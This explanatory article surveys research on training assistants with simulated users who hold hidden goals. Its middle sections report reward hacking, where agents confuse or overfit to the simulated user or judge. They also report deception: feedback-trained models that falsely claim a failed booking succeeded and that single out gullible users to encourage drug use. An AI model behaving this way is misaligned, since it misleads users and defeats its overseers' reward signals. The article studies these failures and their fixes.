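Asking the question helps most when one user in nine is a lawyer, since the two answers are then equally good on average, rather than when lawyers and laypeople are equally common. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking, the question is worthwhile when lawyers make up between about 6 and 50 percent of users.

### Why conversations give hidden goals their strongest case

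The real user's reply can correct what the assistant learned from a wrong mix. In the simulation, asking scores 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67, slightly better than the precise answer's 0.66, so the assistant learns to ask. With real users, it then averages 0.615 − 0.05 = 0.565, only 0.01 below the best it could do. An assistant trained on the same mix but unable to ask would give everyone the precise answer and lose 0.055. Asking therefore reduces the wrong answers caused by the wrong mix, though some of the questions are unnecessary.

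Fixing the user's goal before the conversation starts also makes it possible to fairly compare asking a question with answering immediately. The simulated user answers the question according to that goal, and the judge scores both the resulting answer and the immediate one against it. If the simulator instead invents the preference only when the assistant asks, as in UserRL's gym for vague requests, an immediate answer has no goal to be scored against.

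Wu and colleagues use the multiturn-aware reward to make this comparison. An averaging judge could in principle do the same by simulating the user's reply under each plausible goal and scoring the result, but it would then be running a hidden-goal pipeline itself.

### How a wrong mix teaches too many or too few questions

A pipeline that makes unusual goals too common can teach the assistant to ask too often. Making 40 percent of the simulated users lawyers has this effect in the example, and the sales simulator's uniformly drawn concerns could too. A generator that produces too many typical users has the opposite effect. If only 2 percent of simulated users are lawyers, the question is worth 0.016 and the assistant learns to give the plain answer without asking. If 10 percent of real users are lawyers, the question would have been worth 0.08, which easily justifies asking it. This error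 is harder to notice, because users who get a bad answer may never learn that a question would have led to a better one.

Making unusual goals more common doesn't always lead the assistant to ask more questions. If 80 percent of users are lawyers, the assistant can assume that everyone is, and the question is worth only 0.02. A question's value depends on how often the reply would change the assistant's answer and how much that change would improve the score.

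A question's value also depends on how the simulated user replies. If the reply reveals the goal only 80 percent of the time and is otherwise useless, the value falls from 0.06 to 0.048, slightly below the penalty for asking. Real people sometimes answer "just explain it" or ignore the question, so a simulator that always gives a clear reply makes questions look more valuable than they are.

Developers also decide how much asking a question lowers the reward in training. At the weight that Wu and colleagues used for coding, 0.0005 per token, a question and reply that add 100 tokens to a conversation lower the reward by 0.05. Their engagement score favors questions, and if it outweighs the token penalty, training can produce an assistant that asks too many questions, even with a perfectly realistic mix of goals.

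A question is also worth less if the assistant can write a good answer for a mixed audience. In the contract example, when the assistant can give the two-part answer, the question is worth only 0.052 with 40 percent lawyers and 0.024 with 5 percent. An assistant that never learned to write such an answer would have more reason to ask.

### An early use of simulated future turns

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024), which predates CollabLLM, used simulated replies to label preference pairs for factual questions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models seldom ask for clarification because labelers see only the next response, the same problem that CollabLLM addresses. For instance, a model asked about "football" may assume one sport when the user meant another.

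Their goals came from two collections based on real Google searches, in which several annotators had written the answers they thought were correct. Zhang and colleagues treated each distinct answer as the hidden goal of a different user who had typed the same question. They then labeled responses as follows:

1. The assistant writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A trained simulator replies to each question as each user, based on the answer that this user expects.
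3. The assistant gives a final answer after each reply.
4. Each response gets a score equal to the share of users whose expected answer it leads to. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
5. The scores produce preference pairs for DPO.

Averaging over several goals before choosing a winner avoids much of the problem with labels. A response that leads to the right answer for three of four users then beats one that does so for two. This was possible because the collections supplied several goals for the same request, while most hidden-goal pipelines have only one.

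The averages still give every distinct answer the same weight. If 95 percent of the people who ask a question mean one thing and the rest mean another, each meaning counts for half. The rule for ties also puts almost no penalty on asking a question, since a question beats the direct answer if it helps even one more simulated user. Both choices favor questions that most real users might find unnecessary.

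Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,960 questions, with GPT-4 playing the users. They scored the answers by F1, which falls when a model misses expected answers or gives wrong ones:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
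| Always asks, DPO with simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The DPO models that always ask a question were all trained on the same candidate questions, so the gain of about 4 to 6 points over the ordinary reward model comes from the labels. This is good evidence that a question's simulated consequences are a better guide to its value than how helpful it looks.

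Part of the benefit of asking clarifying questions may be unrealistic. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one correct answer, where there was no ambiguity to resolve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general, but their simulated user is given the correct answer before it replies. Although the researchers discarded test replies that contained the answer word for word, a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating the answer. Someone who searches for a fact usually doesn't know it, so they couldn't give the assistant that kind of help.

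The assistant had more trouble deciding whether to ask a clarifying question than learning what to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose between asking and answering answered 44 percent of the questions directly. Its choices matched the annotators' labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices with the same share of direct answers. It was better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly, with 61.9 percent accuracy compared with 55.4 percent for random choices.

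### Learning what to ask without learning when to stop

Pranav M R and colleagues extend this idea to conversations with many questions and show that their reward approximates the total value of information. Each question's value is the best expected score after the reply minus the best expected score before it. Adding these values over a conversation cancels the intermediate scores and leaves the expected score at the end minus the expected score from the original request. The starting score is the same whatever the assistant asks, so maximizing the final score also maximizes the total value. This result holds only if the assistant makes nearly the best use of the replies, and the reward measures value for the simulated user under the checklist, which may differ from the value for a real person.

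In tests with simulated users, the assistant asked as many questions as there were hidden details. The untrained version recovered 27.7 percent of the details, and the trained version recovered 78.2 percent. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained version recovered 14.8 percent and the trained version 13.6 percent, so training improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. This fits the derivation, because a request that omits the horse and buggy gives the assistant little basis for guessing them, while a good question can reveal them regardless of the mix of pictures in the pipeline.

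They also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point. In principle, this should teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. But when the test users could also stop early, this version recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for the one trained with patient users.

Neither version had learned when to stop asking questions. When they could decide when to stop, they asked on average 1.9 and 4.8 fewer questions than there were hidden details with a patient user, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across both kinds of user. During training, the assistant had always asked until it reached a fixed number of questions or the user stopped answering, so its reward had never depended on its own decision to stop.

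## How training can exploit the simulated user

In hidden-goal training, all of the reward comes from one particular simulated user and judge. An assistant can earn more reward by serving the goal better or by exploiting quirks in the simulated user or judge, which is called simulator exploitation. It may overfit to the way one model phrases its replies, lead the simulated user or judge into a mistake, or please the user in ways that work against the goal. Scoring against the hidden goal helps with this last problem, but it does little about overfitting or errors by the judge.

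### Why training finds quirks

A real service has many users, who react differently to the same message. In training, one language model usually plays every user, with a different goal each time but the same habits. If a certain phrasing makes that model reveal more than the assistant asked for, it will probably work in thousands of conversations. The assistant can learn to use that phrasing without planning to, because its responses vary slightly and training makes the ones that score well more common.

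A simple model shows why the problem can grow as training continues. Suppose a response's score is *s* = *g* + *q*, where *g* is how well it serves the goal and *q* is what it gains from quirks, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the part of a score that comes from quirks is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_q^2}\, s$$

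Early in training, responses differ greatly in how well they serve the goal. If *g* has a variance of 4 and *q* a variance of 1, quirks account for a fifth of a high score. Once the assistant has learned the task, most of its responses serve the goal about equally well. If this reduces the variance of *g* to 1, quirks account for half of a high score. The assistant can then get worse at the task if exploiting a quirk conflicts with serving the goal.

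### Overfitting to a predictable customer

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more predictable simulated user makes this worse. They trained agents to handle customer requests, such as booking a business trip under a company's travel rules. The simulated customer has a description of its goal, and the agent succeeds only if its changes leave a database in exactly the right state. No AI judge is involved in the reward, so the agent can't earn it by sounding convincing, but it can still learn to draw unusually helpful replies from the customer.

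The researchers made the customer more or less predictable by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies. If one word is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1.0, it is 1,024 times as likely at 0.1, so the model gives nearly the same reply every time. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent at each setting, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They tested both agents on τ²-Bench, an extended version of the customer-service test τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

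The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner. Its test scores stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, however, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the agent trained at 0.1.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that get hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent may instead have simply got used to one customer's way of writing and coped badly with another's, which would also fit the results. Either way, training kept rewarding the agent that transferred less well. The evidence covers only one agent model and one unfamiliar customer, and the researchers plot the scores without giving exact values.

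In the study's main result, training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-Bench from 40.7 to 79.5 percent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the reinforcement learning and the test. Much of the gain may transfer to other simulators, because the main training used a temperature of 1.0, which held up well with GPT-4.1 in the smaller experiment. A test with the training simulator can't confirm this, because the overfitted agent passed the same kind of test.

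### Drawing out secrets and unearned reward

Turtle-Gym, one of UserRL's simulated tasks, is a guessing game in which the assistant has to find the hidden twist in a story. It can ask questions and submit explanations for up to 15 turns. In one puzzle, the twist is that the person is a programmer and a "pile of excrement" is old code that is hard to maintain. The twist works like a hidden goal because only the simulated user knows it.

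*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants could earn reward in this game by repeatedly submitting long explanations. In training, Qwen3-8B both played the user and scored the explanations. The long submissions confused it into revealing hidden information or crediting explanations that didn't meet the scoring criteria.

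The researchers measured the problem by dividing the reward in tests, where GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-8B in both roles, by the reward in training. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained with UserRL's method, the ratio was 0.154, meaning the reward was about 85 percent lower in tests than in training. With the researchers' own method, it was 0.575. Together with the test scores below, these ratios imply that the UserRL model earned about twice as much reward as the other model in training but half as much in the test. GPT-4o may be a stricter judge, which would lower both ratios, so the difference between them is better evidence of exploitation than either ratio alone.

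The method first trains the assistant to imitate conversations written by GPT-4o that show useful habits, such as revising a guess when new evidence contradicts it. It then uses reinforcement learning, subtracting reward when the assistant submits explanations on two turns in a row without asking anything in between. It also penalizes the assistant for failing because it used up its text allowance before its turns ran out.

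| 4-billion-parameter model on Turtle-Gym | Test score | Turns spent submitting explanations |
|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.059 | 76% |
| Full method | 0.113 | 29% |
| Without the penalties | 0.081 | 87% |
| Without the imitated habits | 0.115 | 34% |

For this model, the penalties account for most of the improvement. But with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 0.067, and removing either part raised the score slightly, to 0.075 or 0.077. The evidence for the fix is therefore mixed.

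The penalties also don't fix the underlying weakness, because a confused simulated user can still give away the twist. A more direct fix would be to allow only "right" or "wrong" as a reply to a submitted explanation. The judge could still give credit by mistake, but it couldn't reveal anything else.

### Pleasing the user at the goal's expense

An early demonstration of this problem used simulated users without hidden goals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had safety training.

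In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it hadn't tried to book, or to discourage the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

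In another task, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist. Some gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful plans, such as using drugs, while others preferred responsible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize those users and encouraged harmful behavior mainly when talking to them, so a test on typical users could easily miss the problem. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users.

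Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written these users' background information to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which helped the assistant pick them out. Real people would probably give weaker clues. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, and argue only that a minority of people might plausibly rate this way. The study is good evidence of what a model can learn from such ratings, but it can't show how often current assistants behave like this.

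As a remedy, *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the simulated user rate the assistant only after seeing the likely consequences of its advice. For example, a traveler who is falsely told that a booking succeeded might rate the assistant 5 out of 5 at once, but 1 after reaching the airport without a ticket. If the assistant had honestly reported the error, the traveler might have given it 2 at first and 4 after booking another way, so the honest answer would score higher in hindsight.

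Liang and colleagues also tested the method with people. They report that assistants trained with simulated hindsight helped participants achieve their goals better than assistants trained on immediate ratings, and received higher satisfaction ratings. But the method depends on simulating the right consequences. A model given only the conversation might treat the false claim as true and describe a pleasant flight.

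### What a fixed goal prevents

Scoring the assistant against the user's hidden goal can prevent some of the same behavior without simulating the consequences. Suppose the user's recorded goal is to get a flight to New York on Friday, and the judge can check the booking system. The assistant then gets no credit for falsely claiming to have booked the flight or for talking the user out of the trip. This protection is lost if the judge sees only the conversation, because the false claim then looks like a completed booking.

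The goal itself can also be harmful. If a model writes the goal based on what the user said, the goal may be to get encouragement to start drinking again. A goal-aware judge would then rate an answer higher for giving that encouragement, unless the developer added a separate rule about harm. The assistant can also score higher on any part of the reward that doesn't depend on the goal, such as CollabLLM's engagement score, without helping the user.

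Turtle-Gym's reward depended on the hidden twist, and the customer-service agents had to reach an exact database state, but the training reward still became misleading in both cases. Even with a fixed goal, an assistant can exploit the model that answers its questions or decides whether it has succeeded.

### Varying the simulated user

Training with several simulators reduces the benefit of a trick that works on only one of them. Suppose a certain phrasing raises the reward by 0.3 with one simulator, but also makes the answer worse, which lowers the reward by 0.1 with every simulator. An assistant trained only with the simulator it works on gains 0.2 by using the phrasing. If four simulators each supply a quarter of the conversations, the 0.3 increase averages out to 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 reduction. A trick that works on all four still gains the assistant 0.2.

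Raising the temperature, as Zeng and colleagues did, is an easy way to add variety, but it mainly changes how one model words its replies. They also suggest using different underlying models, varied personas, and users who interrupt or make mistakes. Even using several models may add little variety because, as Mehri and colleagues found, many simulators behave alike, and role-played users tend to be too cooperative.

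### Keeping a judge out of training

Developers can also use different judges for training and testing. Switching to GPT-4o revealed the lost reward in Turtle-Gym, and testing with GPT-4.1 revealed when the customer-service agent began to get worse. A developer who had watched the GPT-4.1 score could have stopped training at around step 600.

The separate judge remains useful only if it is kept out of training. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This worked somewhat better than mixing in ordinary safety data, but in some cases the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the judges missed. Adding safety data reduced the harmful behavior only a little but improved scores on safety tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

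A test judge can lose its independence more gradually. If a developer trains 50 versions of an assistant and releases the one the test judge rates highest, that choice also favors versions that happen to suit the judge's quirks. It would be safer to use one judge to choose the version and another, from a different company, to check it once, although the two judges may still share some errors.

### Retraining the simulator

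If an assistant learns to exploit a fixed simulator, a developer could update the simulator during training. Gul and colleagues did something similar with UserLM-2.0 when they kept retraining the classifier that judged how natural it sounded. For an assistant, the developer would find conversations in which the reward rose suspiciously, ask people how they would have replied, and train the simulator on their answers.

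The human answers matter because a simulator could also learn to resist the assistant in unrealistic ways. If its reward depended on making the assistant fail, it might refuse to answer any questions, and the assistant would learn to stop asking. The studies of customer service and Turtle-Gym both kept the simulated user fixed while the agent trained, so they provide no evidence on how well retraining the simulator would work.

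### A test with nine unfamiliar simulators

*MIMESIS*, published in October 2026, reports the broadest of these tests of transfer to unfamiliar simulated users. Researchers at Meta and two universities trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator, MIMESIS-9B, on human conversations, including 2,155 in which people explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. They used those conversations to derive 13 kinds of difficult behavior, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements late, and rewarded the simulator for showing them at suitable moments. They then kept the simulator fixed while training an agent.

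They trained one Qwen3-8B agent with MIMESIS-9B as the user and another with GPT-5.5, using the same algorithm and five of UserRL's gyms. They then tested both agents on all eight gyms with nine other models playing the user. Five were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were simulators built by other researchers. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B had the higher overall score with all nine, by between 1.46 and 4.55 points. Averaging the published results over the nine users gives:

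| | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 |
| Travel booking | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Turtle-Gym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Function task | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| Vague requests | 175 | 165 | 193 |

Training with either simulator produced most of the overall improvement over the untrained agent. The result most relevant to hidden goals is for vague requests, a task neither agent had practiced. Training with GPT-5.5 as the simulator made the agent slightly worse at asking about missing details, while training with MIMESIS-9B made it better.

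Some of the other gains are harder to attribute to a more realistic user. The largest relative gain was on the function task, but Yao and colleagues say fixed rules provide all the feedback and reward there, so a better simulated user can't have improved those conversations directly. The agent may have learned something useful from the other tasks, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. On Turtle-Gym and travel booking, changing the simulator made almost no difference.

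The researchers improved the agent further using the simulator's private thoughts. After each exchange, another model read the simulated user's thought and next message and wrote a note on how the agent could have done better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the agent's response that became more likely after a copy of the agent read the note. This raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1 and helped with all nine users. In these tests, the detailed feedback did not tie the agent more closely to its training simulator.

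*MIMESIS* also includes evidence that its simulator makes tasks about as hard as people do. On τ-bench, an agent's success rates with MIMESIS-9B as the user differed from its rates with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 simulated the user. The comparison may not be quite fair, because the agent was also GPT-5.5, yet its reported success rate with people is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that result, the gaps partly reflect the difference between the two agents.

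Training a simulator to be difficult can also make it more difficult than real users. In one retail task, the customer was a private person who wanted to exchange a desk lamp. The human participant playing this customer asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave them. In the same role, MIMESIS-9B kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer. An agent trained with many such simulated customers might learn to give up on identity checks that most people would complete after a short explanation.

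All nine test users were language models, so success with them doesn't establish that the agent would serve people better. One of them, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the user in the persuasion task, and every agent scored zero with it on that task. Testing with several simulators can reveal that an agent depends on one model's habits, but can miss habits they all share. If all nine reply more patiently than a person would, the agent can pass with all of them and still fail with people who give up after its second question.

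## Tests with real people

Researchers have tested only a few of these assistants with people, and the results seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues found that people liked CollabLLM, which was trained with a role-played user, somewhat better than the untrained model. Suh and colleagues later used the same role-play prompt and found no improvement. Pranav M R and colleagues also prompted an ordinary model to play the user, and their assistant helped people describe a picture.

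### An experiment that changes only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Each copy practiced with a different simulated user, while the judges, the scoring instructions and the training algorithm stayed the same. The four main simulators all ran on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Simulator | Opening message | Later messages |
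|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Invented by the simulator | CollabLLM's role-play prompt |
| Role-play with real openings | Copied from WildChat | CollabLLM's role-play prompt |
| Role-play with personas | Copied from WildChat | The same prompt, with a randomly chosen manner |
| Trained | Copied from WildChat | A model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages |

In the persona version, some users are impatient, some make frequent typos, and some ask for things the assistant can't do, such as checking their mailbox.

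A simulated conversation lasts up to five exchanges. Two AI judges then score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The judges see a short summary of the user's intent, but the assistant doesn't. Each assistant learned from roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

### What 283 people chose

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The program assigned each person a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, such as a blog post about learning a new language as an adult, and answered a few questions about it, including who the audience was.

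They then wrote at least five messages. After each one, they saw responses from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the response they had picked. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices. Ties count as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
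| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained simulator against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practicing with the trained simulator gave the assistant a modest advantage, while practicing with the basic role-played user gave it none that people could detect.

The participants' comments suggest that the two assistants had learned different writing styles. Participants often described the trained-simulator assistant's writing as personal and natural, but some found it too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. One person rejected its draft because it had labeled the paragraphs "First Paragraph" and "Second Paragraph". People liked the role-play assistant's complete drafts and clean structure, but often thought its writing was stiff and used too many bullet points.

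The simulators used to train the two assistants differ in both their opening messages and their replies. The trained simulator starts from real opening messages, while the basic role-played user invents its own. No participant tried an assistant trained with real openings and role-played replies, so the human results can't separate the two effects. Suh and colleagues also trained only one 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator, so the intervals in the table don't include any variation between training runs.

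### How much real opening messages contribute

Another test in the same study does separate the effects. WildBench is a collection of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next response. Three AI judges, none of which took part in training, vote on a checklist of about 11 items written for that conversation. One item, for example, is whether the response acknowledges that the user disliked all but one of the TV shows.

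| Training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | n/a |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The trained simulator leads basic role-play by 7.9 points, and real opening messages alone account for 3.0 of them. If the human results split the same way, more than a third of the benefit comes from copying how people start a conversation, which doesn't require a trained simulator. Personas add another 1.1 points, but the assistant trained with them won only 51 percent of direct comparisons with the one trained without them, which could easily be chance.

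The result in the last row of the table challenges the whole approach. Suh and colleagues trained this version without a simulated user. They gave the assistant real conversations up to a certain message, had it write one response, and rewarded that response immediately. This assistant did about as well as the one trained with the best simulator of the same size, and the two split their direct comparisons almost evenly.

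WildBench favors this method because the test has the same form as the training. It also can't give credit for a question that would improve later responses, since the assistant writes only one response. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant that had practiced with the trained simulator scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. People did not compare these two assistants. A developer who already has real conversations should try this simpler method before building a simulator.

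WildBench also favors assistants that practiced with WildChat users, because its conversations come from the same service. The human study doesn't have this problem, which makes its smaller gain more convincing.

### Differences by task and by simulator size

The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. The assistant that learned from the trained simulator scored higher on the checklist than the one that learned from the basic role-play simulator, by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The difference in mathematics and coding was not statistically significant.

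The trained assistant was more specific, clearer, and better at staying neutral and culturally sensitive than the untrained one. It was not significantly better at calculating, writing correct code, or following instructions about length and format. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which practice with users doesn't change.

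They also tested whether a larger model makes a better simulated user:

| Simulator | Underlying model | Checklist items satisfied by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with personas | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 57.7% |
| | Qwen3, 14 billion | 57.5% |
| | Qwen3, 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Trained | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.7% |
| | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.5% |
| | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.8% |

The largest trained simulator clearly produced the best assistant, which won 56.8 percent of comparisons with the one trained using the 14-billion-parameter version. Suh and colleagues conclude that larger role-playing models bring no such gain, but their evidence allows for a small one. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 in 53.3 percent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Either way, switching to a stronger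 role-playing model helped less than fine-tuning on real messages.

### What simulated tests would have predicted

Human studies are expensive, so it would be useful to know whether a cheaper test gives the same answer. Suh and colleagues had every assistant talk to every simulator, including one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The judges' scores, out of 100, were:

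| User in the test | Untrained | Basic role-play | Real openings | Personas | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Trained on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

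The four trained assistants look almost equally good with the basic role-played user, so a developer who tested only with that user would have little reason to prefer one. Their scores differ by 5 points when the role-played user has personas, and by about 10 when either trained simulator plays the user. In all three of these tests, the assistants rank in the same order as on WildBench. The two assistants included in the human study also ranked in that order.

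The same table would have misled a developer about whether basic role-play helps. The assistant trained with basic role-play scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one, even with an unfamiliar trained simulator (73.0 compared with 61.1), but people liked the two equally. The scores came from the same judges that provided the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. Testing with a different simulated user doesn't correct for this if the judges stay the same.

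Suh and colleagues also checked whether a simulator's resemblance to real users predicts how good an assistant trained with it will be. Simulators that matched real users in message length, meaning, and when they ended the conversation tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's capitalization or average word length made no apparent difference. The study compared only a handful of simulators, so these results are a rough guide to which kinds of realism matter.

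### Describing a photograph

Pranav M R and colleagues tested their question-asking assistant in a preregistered study, meaning they published the plan before collecting data. Participants saw a photograph and had to get an image generator to reproduce it as closely as possible. They wrote a request, then answered the assistant's questions one at a time until they chose to stop or reached 15. The generator produced a single image at the end.

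Each person completed six rounds with different photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained Qwen3-8B, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for close matches but eventually gave it to everyone. The analysis covers 456 rounds by 76 people. The researchers had planned to exclude sessions under 30 minutes but lowered the limit to 25, which affected three participants.

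They measured how much closer the assistant's final description came to the full written description of the photograph, compared with the participant's opening request. They did the same for images generated from the two texts, using the photograph itself as the reference. Average results per round were:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
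| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The trained assistant's conversations improved the description and the image about twice as much, with fewer questions and in 18 percent less time. The assistant also used fewer tokens, mostly because it did less private reasoning before each message, which makes it cheaper to run. The improvement was still larger when the researchers adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions. The difference was clearest in rounds with three to five answers, and they found no significant difference in rounds with none or one. This suggests the improvement came from the questions, but people chose how many to answer, so the rounds may have differed in other ways.

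This training used an ordinary prompted model as the simulated user, so a simulator doesn't always need to be fine-tuned on real messages for gains to carry over to real people.

The gain was smaller with people, however. With simulated users, the trained assistant's advantage in similarity ranged from 0.040 to 0.195, depending on the measure and the rules of the test, but with people it ranged from 0.014 to 0.034. One likely reason is that people left less for the assistant to find out. Half of their opening requests had at least 74 words, while the simulated requests had only one to three sentences. People also answered a median of three questions, compared with an average of between eight and nine in the simulated test where the user answered everything.

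### Broad questions that suited people too

Training taught the assistant to ask broader questions. The untrained version tended to ask about one property, such as the color of lanterns or whether a statue was Roman or Greek. The trained version more often asked what to include in the background or the foreground. People answered the broader questions in longer, fuller sentences and with fewer guesses.

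The simulated user may have encouraged this habit by not following its instructions exactly. It was meant to reveal one detail at a time, but Pranav M R and colleagues audited its answers to the trained assistant and found that 31 percent contained two or more hidden details. Of the details it revealed, 81 percent came in reply to a question about the general topic and 18 percent in reply to a question about that exact detail. A broad question therefore earned more reward than it should have under the rules.

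Asking broad questions also worked with real people, because people looking at a photograph say more when the question is broad. The assistant did not need to learn which details a particular person cared about or how that person would word an answer. In another task, the same approach might have worked only on the simulator.

It is less certain whether people found the conversations easier. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped sooner because they felt they had communicated enough. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained one's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer, so some may have stopped because each question took more effort. The study did not measure how satisfied people were with the result or how tiring they found the questions.

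The study required both the trained and untrained assistants to keep asking questions until the participant stopped them. It therefore shows that training improved the questions, but not that people would choose an assistant that asks questions over one that generates an image immediately and lets them correct it.

### FSPO's test with 50 people

Singh and colleagues tested whether a model trained on the preferences of invented people could adapt to those of real people. Their method, FSPO, involves no simulated conversation. Participants first chose between pairs of responses to some questions, and the model used these choices as examples of their taste. It then answered other questions, and participants compared its answers with those of another model.

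The study used 11 questions and 50 participants, evenly divided by gender and continent. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to those of the original 3-billion-parameter Llama 68.2 percent of the time, and to those of a version trained to imitate varied responses from the same dataset 72.3 percent of the time. With synthetic users, FSPO had beaten the original model 82.6 percent of the time, so its advantage was smaller with people but still substantial. Singh and colleagues call the study preliminary. Their statistical test also treats every choice as independent, although each participant made several.

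It is harder to tell how much of the win came from adapting to the individual. In the synthetic tests, a model given ordinary preference training, apparently without any examples of the user's choices, beat the original model 72.4 percent of the time. People may therefore have preferred FSPO's answers partly because preference training had improved them for everyone. Participants did not compare FSPO with that model. Showing them some answers adapted to a different participant would have measured the benefit of personalization directly.

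### Why the human results differ

The four studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| Study | Simulated user | What the training judge had | Assistant | How people tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Role-played | A finished article | 8 billion | Each person used one assistant and rated it |
| Suh and colleagues | Role-played or trained | A short summary of the intent | 3 billion | Each person chose between two responses at every turn |
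| Pranav M R and colleagues | Prompted | A list of hidden details | 8 billion | Each person used both assistants, and software measured the match |
| Singh and colleagues | None (personas only) | A detailed persona | 3 billion | Each person chose between two answers |

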